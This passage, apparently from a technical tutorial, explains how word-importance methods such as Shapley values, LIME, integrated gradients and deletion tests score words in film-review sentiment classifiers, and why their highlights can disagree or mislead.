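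The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. Dividing by this number gives every set size the same total weight. Equivalently, φᵢ is the average change in the output when word i is added, if we start with no words and add them in random order.

In the toy model, "excellent" and "superb" can be added in two orders. In either order, the first word raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word's average contribution is 0.5.

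Researchers favour this formula because it is the only one that meets four conditions, as Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full review and the empty one, interchangeable words get equal scores, a word that never changes the output gets 0, and a word's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each. Unlike integrated gradients, Shapley values depend only on the outputs for versions of the review with each word either kept or removed, so two classifiers that agree on all of those versions get the same scores.

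The drawback is that the exact formula needs the classifier's output for every subset of the review's words, and a 200-word review has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

### Estimating Shapley values

The simplest way to estimate the scores is to shuffle the words, add them one by one, and record how much each one changes the output. One shuffle of a 200-word review takes 201 runs of the model and gives one sample per word. Each word's score is the average of its samples over as many shuffles as the user has computing time for.

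KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator, fits a linear model to the outputs for random subsets, much as LIME does. It differs in two respects. The linear model must match the true output for the full review and for the empty one, and a subset that keeps k of the n words gets the weight

1 / (k × (n − k) × C(n, k))

With SHAP's weights, a fit to all the subsets returns the exact Shapley values, and a fit to a sample returns an estimate. The weights are largest for reviews that are nearly complete or nearly empty. For a review of 200 words, the 200 subsets that lack one word have about 50 times the total weight of all the subsets that lack exactly half. LIME, in contrast, gives little weight to nearly empty reviews. LIME and SHAP can therefore rank the words of one review differently even when both are computed correctly.

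Many estimators run the classifier on each subset of words and on its complement, the words left out. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this helps because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the outputs of such pairs, and pairing separates these differences from everything else in the outputs. They compared estimators on IMDB excerpts of 14 tokens, which have only 16,384 subsets, so they could compute the exact values. After 1,440 runs of a DistilBERT classifier (a smaller version of BERT), the mean squared error was 0.00062 for shuffling and 0.000077 for an improved form of KernelSHAP. Their own method, OddSHAP, reached 0.000046. RegressionMSR, which first fits decision trees to the outputs and then corrects their errors, did best with 0.000031, one-twentieth of the error for shuffling. But 1,440 runs cover 9% of the subsets of a 14-token excerpt and a far smaller share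 of those of a whole review, so these errors do not apply to full-length reviews.

Removing words in groups also reduces the number of times the model must be run. Kang and colleagues mention methods that score whole paragraphs first and then sentences or words. A review of ten sentences has 1,024 subsets of sentences, few enough to run the model on all of them. But a sentence that praises the acting and condemns the plot may score near zero, and a program that scores words only within high-scoring sentences would then skip the words in that sentence.

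### What takes a removed word's place

Methods remove a word in different ways. LIME deletes it, which shortens the text and puts the words on either side next to each other. Kang and colleagues replace it with BERT's unknown-word token, which keeps the other words in position but marks where the word was. [MASK] does the same, though it was at least used in BERT's pretraining. With all three, the classifier must label text that nobody would write. For example, deleting "fails" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves "Her acting never to impress". If the output changes, the cause may be the loss of the word or the broken sentence.

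In 2020 two teams of researchers proposed filling the gap left by a removed word with likely replacements, to avoid broken sentences. Their method, input marginalisation, uses the language model BERT to list these replacements, runs the classifier with each one and averages the outputs, weighted by each replacement's probability. The removed word's score is the difference, on a logarithmic scale, between the output for the original text and this average.

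Pham and colleagues found a flaw in it that no amount of computation can repair. One of their SST sentences calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. With "stepping" hidden, BERT gives it a probability of 0.979. Now imagine a classifier that depends entirely on this word and returns 0.90 for "positive" when it is there and 0.10 when any other word replaces it. The weighted average is

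0.979 × 0.90 + 0.021 × 0.10 = 0.883

which is almost the same as the original 0.90. The word that decides the label gets a score near zero, because the method has nearly always replaced it with itself.

Such a score hardly depends on the classifier. The team showed this by giving the classifiers' last layer random weights. In an example from e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three randomisations. Across SST-2, randomising flipped the sign of a word's score 62% of the time with input marginalisation and 71% with plain leave-one-out. The problem is common, since BERT's best guess for a hidden word was right for about 49% of words in SST and 65% in MultiRC.

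The highlight is supposed to explain the classifier, so the near-zero score for "stepping" can't be justified by the fact that the word adds little for an English reader who has seen "stone". In tests that did not favour one kind of replacement, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than deleting the word.

Substituting other words instead of deleting can help more when a method removes many words at once. LIME deletes about half of the tokens on average, and on SST these deletions lowered the classifier's accuracy by 16.38 points, compared with 3.52 for deleting a single token. Part of that loss is unavoidable because the deleted words carried evidence, but part may come from the garbled text. When Pham and colleagues replaced the words LIME removes with BERT's top guesses, the scores did slightly but consistently better in tests that remove the highest-scoring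 words and retrain the classifier. The scores agreed slightly less well with the words that people had marked, which makes them less plausible but doesn't show that they are less faithful to the model.

### Scores for combinations of words

If the toy model instead requires both words, f is 1 when the review contains both "excellent" and "superb", and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.5, because whichever word is added second gets all the credit. A highlight based on these values therefore looks the same whether either word is enough or both are required.

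An interaction score tells the two models apart. For two words it is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the original toy model, where the words duplicate each other, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the new one, where they have an effect only together. In a longer review, an interaction score averages this quantity over the sets of other words that might be present. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which covers groups of any size.

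Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why interactions between words matter in reviews. Masking "never" changes the classifier's output from positive to negative. Methods that give each word a single score mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, though neither is a word of praise. An interaction score can assign the effect to the pair.

The obstacle is again the number of combinations. A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs of words, 1.3 million triples and 2.5 billion groups of five. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, assumes that only a few of these groups matter. It represents the classifier's output as a sum of terms, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of the words in one group are missing. To find the large terms without trying every group, it chooses which words to remove together using an error-correcting code, the kind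 used to recover messages from noisy signals.

SPEX was tested on 152 IMDB reviews and 8 from SST, with a DistilBERT classifier. Each method had to predict the classifier's logit for 10,000 random maskings of each review. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average logit, and negative for worse ones. The Banzhaf value is like the Shapley value but gives every subset of words the same weight.

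| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

On reviews of ordinary length, a single score for each word explains a little over 60% of the variation in the logit. SPEX explains about half of the remaining variation in reviews of 128–255 words, and rather less in longer ones. But these figures are for reviews with about half their words masked, and a classifier may combine words differently in an unmasked review.

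SHAP's very poor figures do not make its scores worthless, because, as Kang and colleagues point out, Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full review, not to predict the outputs for all the partial ones. In the toy model, the equally weighted linear fit gives each word 0.5, starts from 0.25 for the empty review, and has an R² of 0.67. Shapley values also give each word 0.5, but they must start from the empty review's true output of 0, and their R² is 0.33.

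At the settings in the table, SPEX runs the classifier 35,328 times for a review of 216 to 466 words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this to about a tenth in *ProxySPEX*, with equally accurate predictions. They noticed that when a group of words has a large term, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX therefore fits boosted trees to the classifier's outputs for random maskings and extracts the interactions from them.

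On 20 IMDB reviews of 256 to 512 words, the tree-based method predicted DistilBERT's output better than a linear model did. Its lead grew with the number of runs because the linear model soon stopped improving. Removing the words it picked out also changed the output more. The method cut the time needed about threefold, a smaller reduction than in the number of runs, because DistilBERT is quick to run and fitting the trees also takes time. The interactions it finds are those in the trees, so Butler and colleagues warn that they may not reflect what the classifier does where the trees predict it badly.

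ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, uses the sampled outputs to correct the trees' errors, and it had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. But they recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, so ProxySHAP would usually have to score a full-length review without it.

Interactions between words remain hard to read even when the estimates improve. ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to describe the classifier's behaviour on one review, many of them for overlapping groups of words. A reader can quickly take in a review coloured with one shade per word, but the colours cannot show that "never" and "fails" express praise only when they appear together.

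## Why can the highlighted words differ from what the model used?

The colours on a review can mislead even when the software applies the importance formula correctly to every word. The causes lie in the scores themselves, the way people write reviews, what the classifier has learned, and how readers judge colours.

### Methods that measure different things

In the SST-2 sentence discussed earlier, "eastwood" gets the highest score from the L2 norm of the gradient and the lowest from gradient × input. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* also shows scores for that sentence from LIME, which ranks "eastwood" lowest too, and from integrated gradients, which put it in the middle. All four sets of scores explain the same prediction by the same BERT model. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with a label could not tell from them whether this sentence supports the suspicion.

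Each of the four scores measures a different effect of the word, so a word can rank high on one and low on another without any error in the calculation. For example, a token that counts strongly against the label can have a long gradient and a very negative gradient × input score, which would put it first when ranked by gradient length and last when ranked by gradient × input.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) gives seven sets of scores for another sentiment prediction. All seven mark "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient × input show it as negative. Only the two sets based on attention weights rank "popular" first.

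Researchers choose such examples because they are striking, so the examples are weak evidence of how often methods disagree. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2021) compared how different methods ranked all the tokens in 500 IMDB test reviews of at most 240 tokens, for two classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

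| Methods compared | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |

At a τ of 0.65, two methods order about 83% of token pairs the same way. At a τ of 0.11, they agree on 55%, compared with 50% by chance. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate (87.2% and 89.0%), so a worse model does not explain the drop in agreement.

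The figures for DistilBERT probably overstate the disagreement about the words that matter. Most tokens in a review are neutral, and their ranking may be mostly noise, yet they count as much in τ as "awful" does. LIME also ran on only 1,000 samples, far fewer than the roughly 4,000 that *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* found necessary for stable scores on IMDB. But the last row doesn't involve LIME, and agreement there is still very low.

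In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six methods to an LSTM that sorts AG News items by topic. They compared only the 11 highest-ranked words, a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. This measure is strict, because two otherwise identical lists score zero if the last word of one is moved to the front. When the team counted shared words regardless of rank, the gradient and gradient × input had 61% in common, one of the better results. Two random selections would share about 25%.

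Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements in their work. A second study showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they dealt with the conflicts. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Why agreement does not settle the matter

Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee that their scores show what the model used. In the toy model f = min(1, x1 + x2), a review with both "excellent" and "superb" gets its entire output from those two words, but leave-one-out and the plain gradient both give each word a score of 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each word 0.5. If a user trusts the scores on which most methods agree, the result can therefore depend on which methods they ran.

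Some methods also agree because they share a formula. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, and in the comparison by Neely and colleagues the two had a τ of 0.94 on IMDB with the LSTM. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the highlighted words are the ones the model used.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control how much importance methods disagree about a model when they train it. This may spare users some confusion, but if methods agree because a developer trained the model to make them agree, their agreement is not independent evidence of what the model used. Krishna and colleagues also note that people can deliberately manipulate LIME and SHAP scores.

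Disagreement between methods also doesn't prove that a method is wrong. Neely and colleagues argue that a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. They recommend that researchers stop judging methods by how well they agree with one another unless the correct ranking is known. A follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), reaches the same conclusion and gives examples where the average τ across all methods is 0.01 and 0.05.

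### One number for each word

Suppose a classifier gives these outputs for the phrase "not good" and its parts, with positive numbers for praise:

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "good" | 1 |
| "not" and "good" | −1 |

To compute Shapley values, we add the words in both possible orders. If "not" comes first, it changes nothing, and "good" then lowers the output from 0 to −1. If "good" comes first, it raises the output to 1, and "not" then lowers it to −1. The average change is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 for "good" and (0 − 2)/2 = −1 for "not".

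Leave-one-out starts from the full phrase. Deleting "good" changes the output from −1 to 0, so the score for "good" is −1. Deleting "not" changes the output from −1 to 1, so the score for "not" is −2.

| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The two methods treat the joint effect of the words differently. The words' interaction score is −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2. Shapley values assign half of this to each word, and for "good" that −1 happens to cancel the 1 it scores by itself. Leave-one-out assigns the full −2 to each word, so it counts the joint effect twice and the scores add up to −3.

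Gradient methods disagree in the same way. For a network that computes x_good − 2 × x_not × x_good, integrated gradients with an empty phrase as the baseline gives the Shapley values, and gradient × input gives the leave-one-out scores.

With Shapley values, the highlight leaves "good" uncoloured, as if the classifier had ignored it. A second classifier that does ignore "good" and returns −1 whenever "not" is present has the same Shapley values for the phrase, 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". The two highlights are identical, even though deleting "good" would change the first classifier's output from −1 to 0 and leave the second's at −1. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two classifiers, because it gives "good" a score of −1 for the first and 0 for the second. But the −1 doesn't show that the first classifier treats "good" as praise when the word stands alone.

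### Long reviews repeat their verdict

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains at least one word of praise, such as "excellent", "gripping" or "moving", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains two or more of these words, leave-one-out gives each of them 0, as in the toy model. Shapley values give each of k such words 1/k, so "excellent" gets 1 in a review where it is the only word of praise and 0.1 in a review with nine others. The classifier treats "excellent" the same way in both reviews, and the paler colour in the second shows only that other words would have had the same effect.

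In this example, each word of praise is enough on its own to produce the label, so removing any one of them would not change it. If one method highlights "gripping" and another highlights "moving", each identifies a word that could have produced the label but leaves out the others.

Attempts to reverse the verdict of IMDB reviews suggest that many have this kind of redundancy. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite reviews to express the opposite opinion, without unnecessary changes. Two workers rewrote each review separately. In reviews of up to 50 tokens, both workers changed 41.6% of the positions that either one changed, compared with only 16.2% in reviews of 301 to 329 tokens. Some decline is natural because a longer text offers more places to edit, but a decline is also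 what we would expect if long reviews express their verdict in many places.

A program can also search for such edits. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, used one to change the labels that a RoBERTa classifier assigned to IMDB reviews. The program blanks out the tokens with the largest gradients. A second language model, trained to complete reviews so that they fit a given label, then fills the gaps. The program tries blanking out different numbers of tokens, generates many candidate texts, and keeps the smallest edit it finds that changes the label.

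The program changed the label of every review, but its edits altered an average of 17.3% of the words, or about 40 words in a 230-word review. Smaller edits may exist, since the search is not exhaustive. For 76 reviews, the team could compare the program's edits with human edits that also changed the label. The program altered only 30% of the tokens that people had altered. A random selection of the same size would have included at most about 18% of them, so the two sets of edits overlapped more than by chance but mostly changed different words.

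Not every review has this redundancy. For 902 of the 5,000 reviews, editing at most 5% of the words was enough, and these small edits led the team to a different problem.

### Ratings in the text

One review praises a film for its depth of character and "outstanding acting abilities", and ends with "7/10". When the program changed only the rating, to "4/10", the classifier labelled the review negative. This classifier was right on 95.9% of the test reviews.

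The dataset leaves out reviews with five or six stars, so the smallest rating change that switches the class is from 7 to 4. A reviewer who includes the rating in the text almost states the label.

Ross and colleagues then checked which tokens the 902 small edits removed or inserted more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. In edits that made a review negative, the most over-represented removals were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable". In edits that made a review positive, the most over-represented removal was "4/10", and the over-represented insertions included "10", "excellent" and "amazing". They concluded that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a score. But they had selected reviews whose classification a small edit could reverse, and such reviews are more likely to contain a rating.

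In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues measured the effect on 100 test reviews that all contain a rating, using a BERT classifier trained on 5,000 reviews. They also used these reviews to test whether attribution methods highlight the ratings.

| Change to the rating | Labels that changed |
|---|---|
| Removed | 9% |
| Subtracted from 10 | 34% |
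| Set to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

The rating clearly influences this classifier, but 62% of the labels stayed the same even with the most extreme contrary rating, so the classifier was still using the text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* describes BERT classifiers as largely ignoring the text of a review that contains a rating. That description is too strong for this classifier, though one trained on all 25,000 training reviews might depend on ratings more.

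The gap between 9% and 38% also matters for importance scores. A rating usually agrees with the text around it, so removing it can leave the label unchanged, just as removing one word of praise can. A method that removes words may therefore give the rating a low score even in a review where a different rating would have changed the label.

A rating also consists of several tokens that mean little separately. Both "7/10" and "1/10" contain "10", and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* points out that "3" alone does not indicate sentiment. The label depends on how the tokens are combined and ordered, which colouring each token separately cannot show. A reader who sees "outstanding acting" coloured in the war film review has no reason to suspect that the third-to-last token could have reversed the label.

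### Reviews rewritten to the opposite verdict

The rewritten reviews of Kaushik and colleagues can be used to find shortcuts that are harder to spot than a rating. The team drew 2,500 training reviews at random, after excluding the longest fifth, and had workers rewrite each one to reverse its verdict. Workers changed "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic", for example, or "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". They were asked not to change anything that didn't affect the verdict, such as the plot, the cast and the genre.

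The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers on 488 original test reviews and on their rewritten versions. The SVM (support vector machine) is a linear classifier that uses weighted word counts.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, rewritten | LSTM, original | LSTM, rewritten | BERT, original | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
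| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3% | 91.2% | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The SVM trained on original reviews does no better than guessing on the rewritten ones. The same kind of classifier reaches 91.2% on rewritten reviews when trained on rewritten ones, so word counts contain enough information to label most of them. Sarcasm and other subtleties that word counts miss therefore can't be the main reason the first SVM fails.

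Part of the explanation is that the SVM relied on words that predict the label but don't express an opinion. Its strong signs of a positive review included "romantic", "life", "my" and "has", and its signs of a negative review included "horror", "script", "minutes" and "jesus". Romantic films presumably get better reviews than horror films in this collection. A worker who turns praise for a romantic film into a complaint leaves "romantic" in place, so the word now predicts the wrong label. When the SVM learns from original and rewritten reviews together, "romantic" appears under both labels and its weight shrinks.

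The SVM may still have learned more than shortcuts despite scoring 51%, because the leftover words in a rewritten review favour the wrong label, which is a harsher test than removing them. To measure how well these words predict the label on their own, the team deleted the passages workers had changed, then trained new classifiers on the rest of the training reviews. Accuracy on ordinary test reviews was 57.8% for the SVM, 60.2% for the LSTM and 49.2% for BERT. The leftover text predicts the label only weakly, and BERT could not use it at all in this experiment.

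The workers' writing habits may also explain some of the gap. BERT distinguished original from rewritten reviews with 77.3% accuracy, so the rewrites have a recognisable style, and a classifier trained on one kind may do worse on the other for that reason.

BERT's smaller losses do not show that it avoided the rating shortcut either. The workers reversed ratings along with the rest of the verdict, so a classifier that relied on a typed rating would still label such a review correctly. The rewritten reviews can reveal dependence only on text the workers left unchanged.

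The SVM is linear, so its importance scores are exact. A correct highlight of an enthusiastic review would colour "romantic" and perhaps "has" as reasons for the label. Most readers would think the attribution method was faulty and prefer one that coloured only "wonderful", even though that method would be less faithful to what the model used.

### What theory rules out

The two classifiers for "not good" had the same Shapley values, but removing a word affected them differently. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a similar ambiguity affects every method that satisfies both completeness, which fixes the sum of the scores, and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

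Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Suppose a user wants to know how the output would respond if one feature moved within some range around its present value, for instance whether it would rise or fall. The user sees only the scores and has to choose between the two possibilities. Let specificity be the probability of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model that behaves that way. Then

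specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so the scores cannot guarantee a better result than chance.

A single feature is enough to illustrate the proof. Suppose its reference value is 0 and its present value is 1. Model A returns the feature itself, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the present value and keeps falling beyond it. Both outputs are 1 higher at the present value than at the reference, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both models. But increasing the feature slightly above its present value raises A's output and lowers B's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any two behaviours near the present value, one can build two models that share that score but behave in those two ways. Linearity extends the argument to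 models with many features.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the reference inputs lie outside the range in question. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, like A and B, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

Film reviews only partly meet the first condition. Integrated gradients work on embeddings, which are continuous, so the theorem can apply to this method. But it then concerns small changes to the numbers in an embedding, which few readers of a highlight want to know about. When a method only keeps or removes words, each feature has two values. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof extends to discrete features only if they have more than a few values. For words that are either present or absent, the "not good" example is a better warning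 than the theorem.

The theorem is also about the worst case, so it does not show that integrated gradients mislead users about any particular trained classifier. For the average case, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the score has the wrong sign in between a quarter and a half of cases for models of the form axⁿ − x with a random a. They also ran experiments with real networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none on text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost every task. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

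Several things remain possible. Scores are correct for linear models, and the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output moves by at least ε when a feature varies within a distance δ, and the output never changes faster than L per unit. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

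1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance of detection. The runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and an example with ten features needs about 20,000. Pezeshkpour and colleagues similarly changed the ratings and ran the classifier again, which showed directly whether the ratings mattered, without importance scores.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each feature its own score fails even for very simple functions in which a single group of features belongs together. It also proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features. For "not good", that would mean one score for the phrase.

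### How readers see the colours

Even if the scores are faithful and the software draws them correctly, the reader still has to interpret them. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word in a shade of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any pattern in the 7,500 ratings that the colour didn't explain had to come from the display or the workers.

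Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But among words with the same colour, longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, perhaps because they have a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ones, which suggests that people partly reported what would have mattered to them. One worker was puzzled that a full stop could be important and gave a red one after "Room was amazing" a 3, discounting the kind of evidence that would reveal a shortcut.

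Word length again affected how important words seemed to readers when the sentences were in German, and in a third study that shaded words by integrated gradients instead of at random. The effect of a word's sentiment did not reappear in the third study, so it is less certain. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect of word length using Wikipedia texts and SHAP scores, and found that the words next to a highlighted word also change how important it seems. Researchers have not yet repeated such studies with whole IMDB reviews, where a reader sees hundreds of coloured words at once.

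Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length, but users may not like them. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to classify 200 research articles each, with words marked according to a model's attention weights. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated the helpfulness of the marked words in systematic reviews at 2.58 when the marking was a coloured background and 1.75 when it was a bar under each word. The bars, which these experts liked least, resemble the display that Schuff and colleagues found less misleading. However, five people are too few for firm conclusions, and helpfulness ratings don't measure accuracy.

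## How can an explanation be tested by deleting words?

The obvious way to test a highlight is to delete the highlighted words from the review and run the classifier again. If the classifier relied on those words, its output should change more than it would if the same number of other words were deleted. The tests that ranked LRP above plain gradients on IMDB used this method. Deletion tests don't depend on anyone's opinion of the words, so they test whether highlights are faithful rather than plausible. Their weakness is that a review missing most of its words is unlike the text the classifier was trained on.

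### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the test its standard form. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label, along with scores for comparing explanations. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its own label for the full review x, and let r be the rationale, which here means the highest-scoring words. Then

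comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the label becomes much less probable when the highlighted words are deleted. Low sufficiency means the label is about as probable with only the highlighted words as with the whole review. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because the highlighted words are sufficient when the score is close to zero. Both scores can be negative, since deleting words sometimes makes a classifier more confident in the label.

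Attribution methods score every token, so somebody has to decide how many tokens count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. Here is an invented example, in which a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90 for "positive":

| Highlighted share | p without these tokens | Drop | p with only these tokens | Drop |
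|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| Average | | 0.234 | | 0.134 |

The comprehensiveness is 0.234 and the sufficiency is 0.134. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what a random choice of words would score, so DeYoung and colleagues also give tokens random scores ten times and report the average. The next table shows their results for a classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM, using reviews from Pang and Lee's older collection rather than IMDB. The last column shows how well the scores match the passages people marked, and higher is better.

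| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

All three methods beat the random control on both tests. But random deletion alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.058, nearly half the 0.129 for attention weights, so the 0.129 looks better than it should without the control. The three methods also rank in the opposite order on their match with people than on comprehensiveness, so someone choosing by eye would have picked the method whose words mattered least when deleted.

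### Reviews with most of the words missing

At a cut-off of 1%, the classifier labels an IMDB review of average length from about three words. Its training data contained no texts like this, so the input is out-of-distribution, and a classifier's output on such inputs is partly arbitrary.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. On strange inputs, such as reviews with words replaced, the output also depends heavily on things nobody wanted explained, such as the random numbers from which training started. They find the usual objection, that the output may have changed because the text was broken and not because the words were lost, incomplete. For a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused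 the change.

Their example is a BERT model that learns to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. To score a word, the method replaces it with [MASK], so every score depends on the model's output for a lone [MASK], which never appears in the training data. Suppose that two training runs both give "superb" a probability of 0.95 for "positive", but that one gives the lone [MASK] 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The importance of "superb" is then 0.45 in one run and 0.05 in the other, although both models learned the same thing about the word. (The probabilities are invented.)

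A strange input can also leave the output unchanged when one would expect it to change. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) introduces input reduction, which removes unimportant words one at a time for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. People label the remaining fragments much less accurately than the full texts. The paper demonstrates this mainly on tasks with two input texts and reports similar results for IMDB reviews. It attributes the unchanged predictions partly to overconfidence. Such a fragment can get an excellent sufficiency score whether it contains what the model used or the model is confident about almost any fragment.

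### Retraining after each deletion

One reply is to train a new classifier on reviews with the same gaps, so that it is familiar with them. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For reviews, the tester masks the 10% of tokens that the attribution method scores highest in every training and test review, trains a new classifier and measures its accuracy, then does the same for the top 20%, and so on. The tester also trains a second series of classifiers on reviews with the same shares of tokens masked at random. If the attribution method works, the first series should lose accuracy faster than the second.

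Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, point out that repetition in the text can make this test misleading. Take the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A method that correctly ranks "great" first may give "liked" a low score because the classifier could judge the review without it. Once "great" is masked, the new classifier learns from "liked" and stays accurate, so the method does badly on the test even though its ranking was correct. Recursive ROAR, their version of the test, recomputes the scores with the newly trained classifier after each step and then masks a further 10% of the words. On an artificial problem with sixteen features, four of them useful and interchangeable, Recursive ROAR removed the features in the right order and plain ROAR did not.

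They summarise the two accuracy curves in one number, the area between the random curve and the method's curve, divided by the area between the random curve and the accuracy that remains when every token is masked. An invented example with only three points shows the arithmetic:

| Tokens masked | F1, random | F1, method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

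With the points joined by straight lines, the area between the two curves is 0.10, and the area between the random curve and the accuracy floor of 0.5 is 0.25. The score is the first area divided by the second, which is 40%. Random masking scores 0%, and a method that brought accuracy down to the floor immediately would score 100%.

On IMDB, the scores were as follows, averaged over five training runs:

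| Method | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| Attention weights | 29.8% | not tested |
| Gradient × input | 28.4% | 16.9% |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 3.1% | 25.4% |

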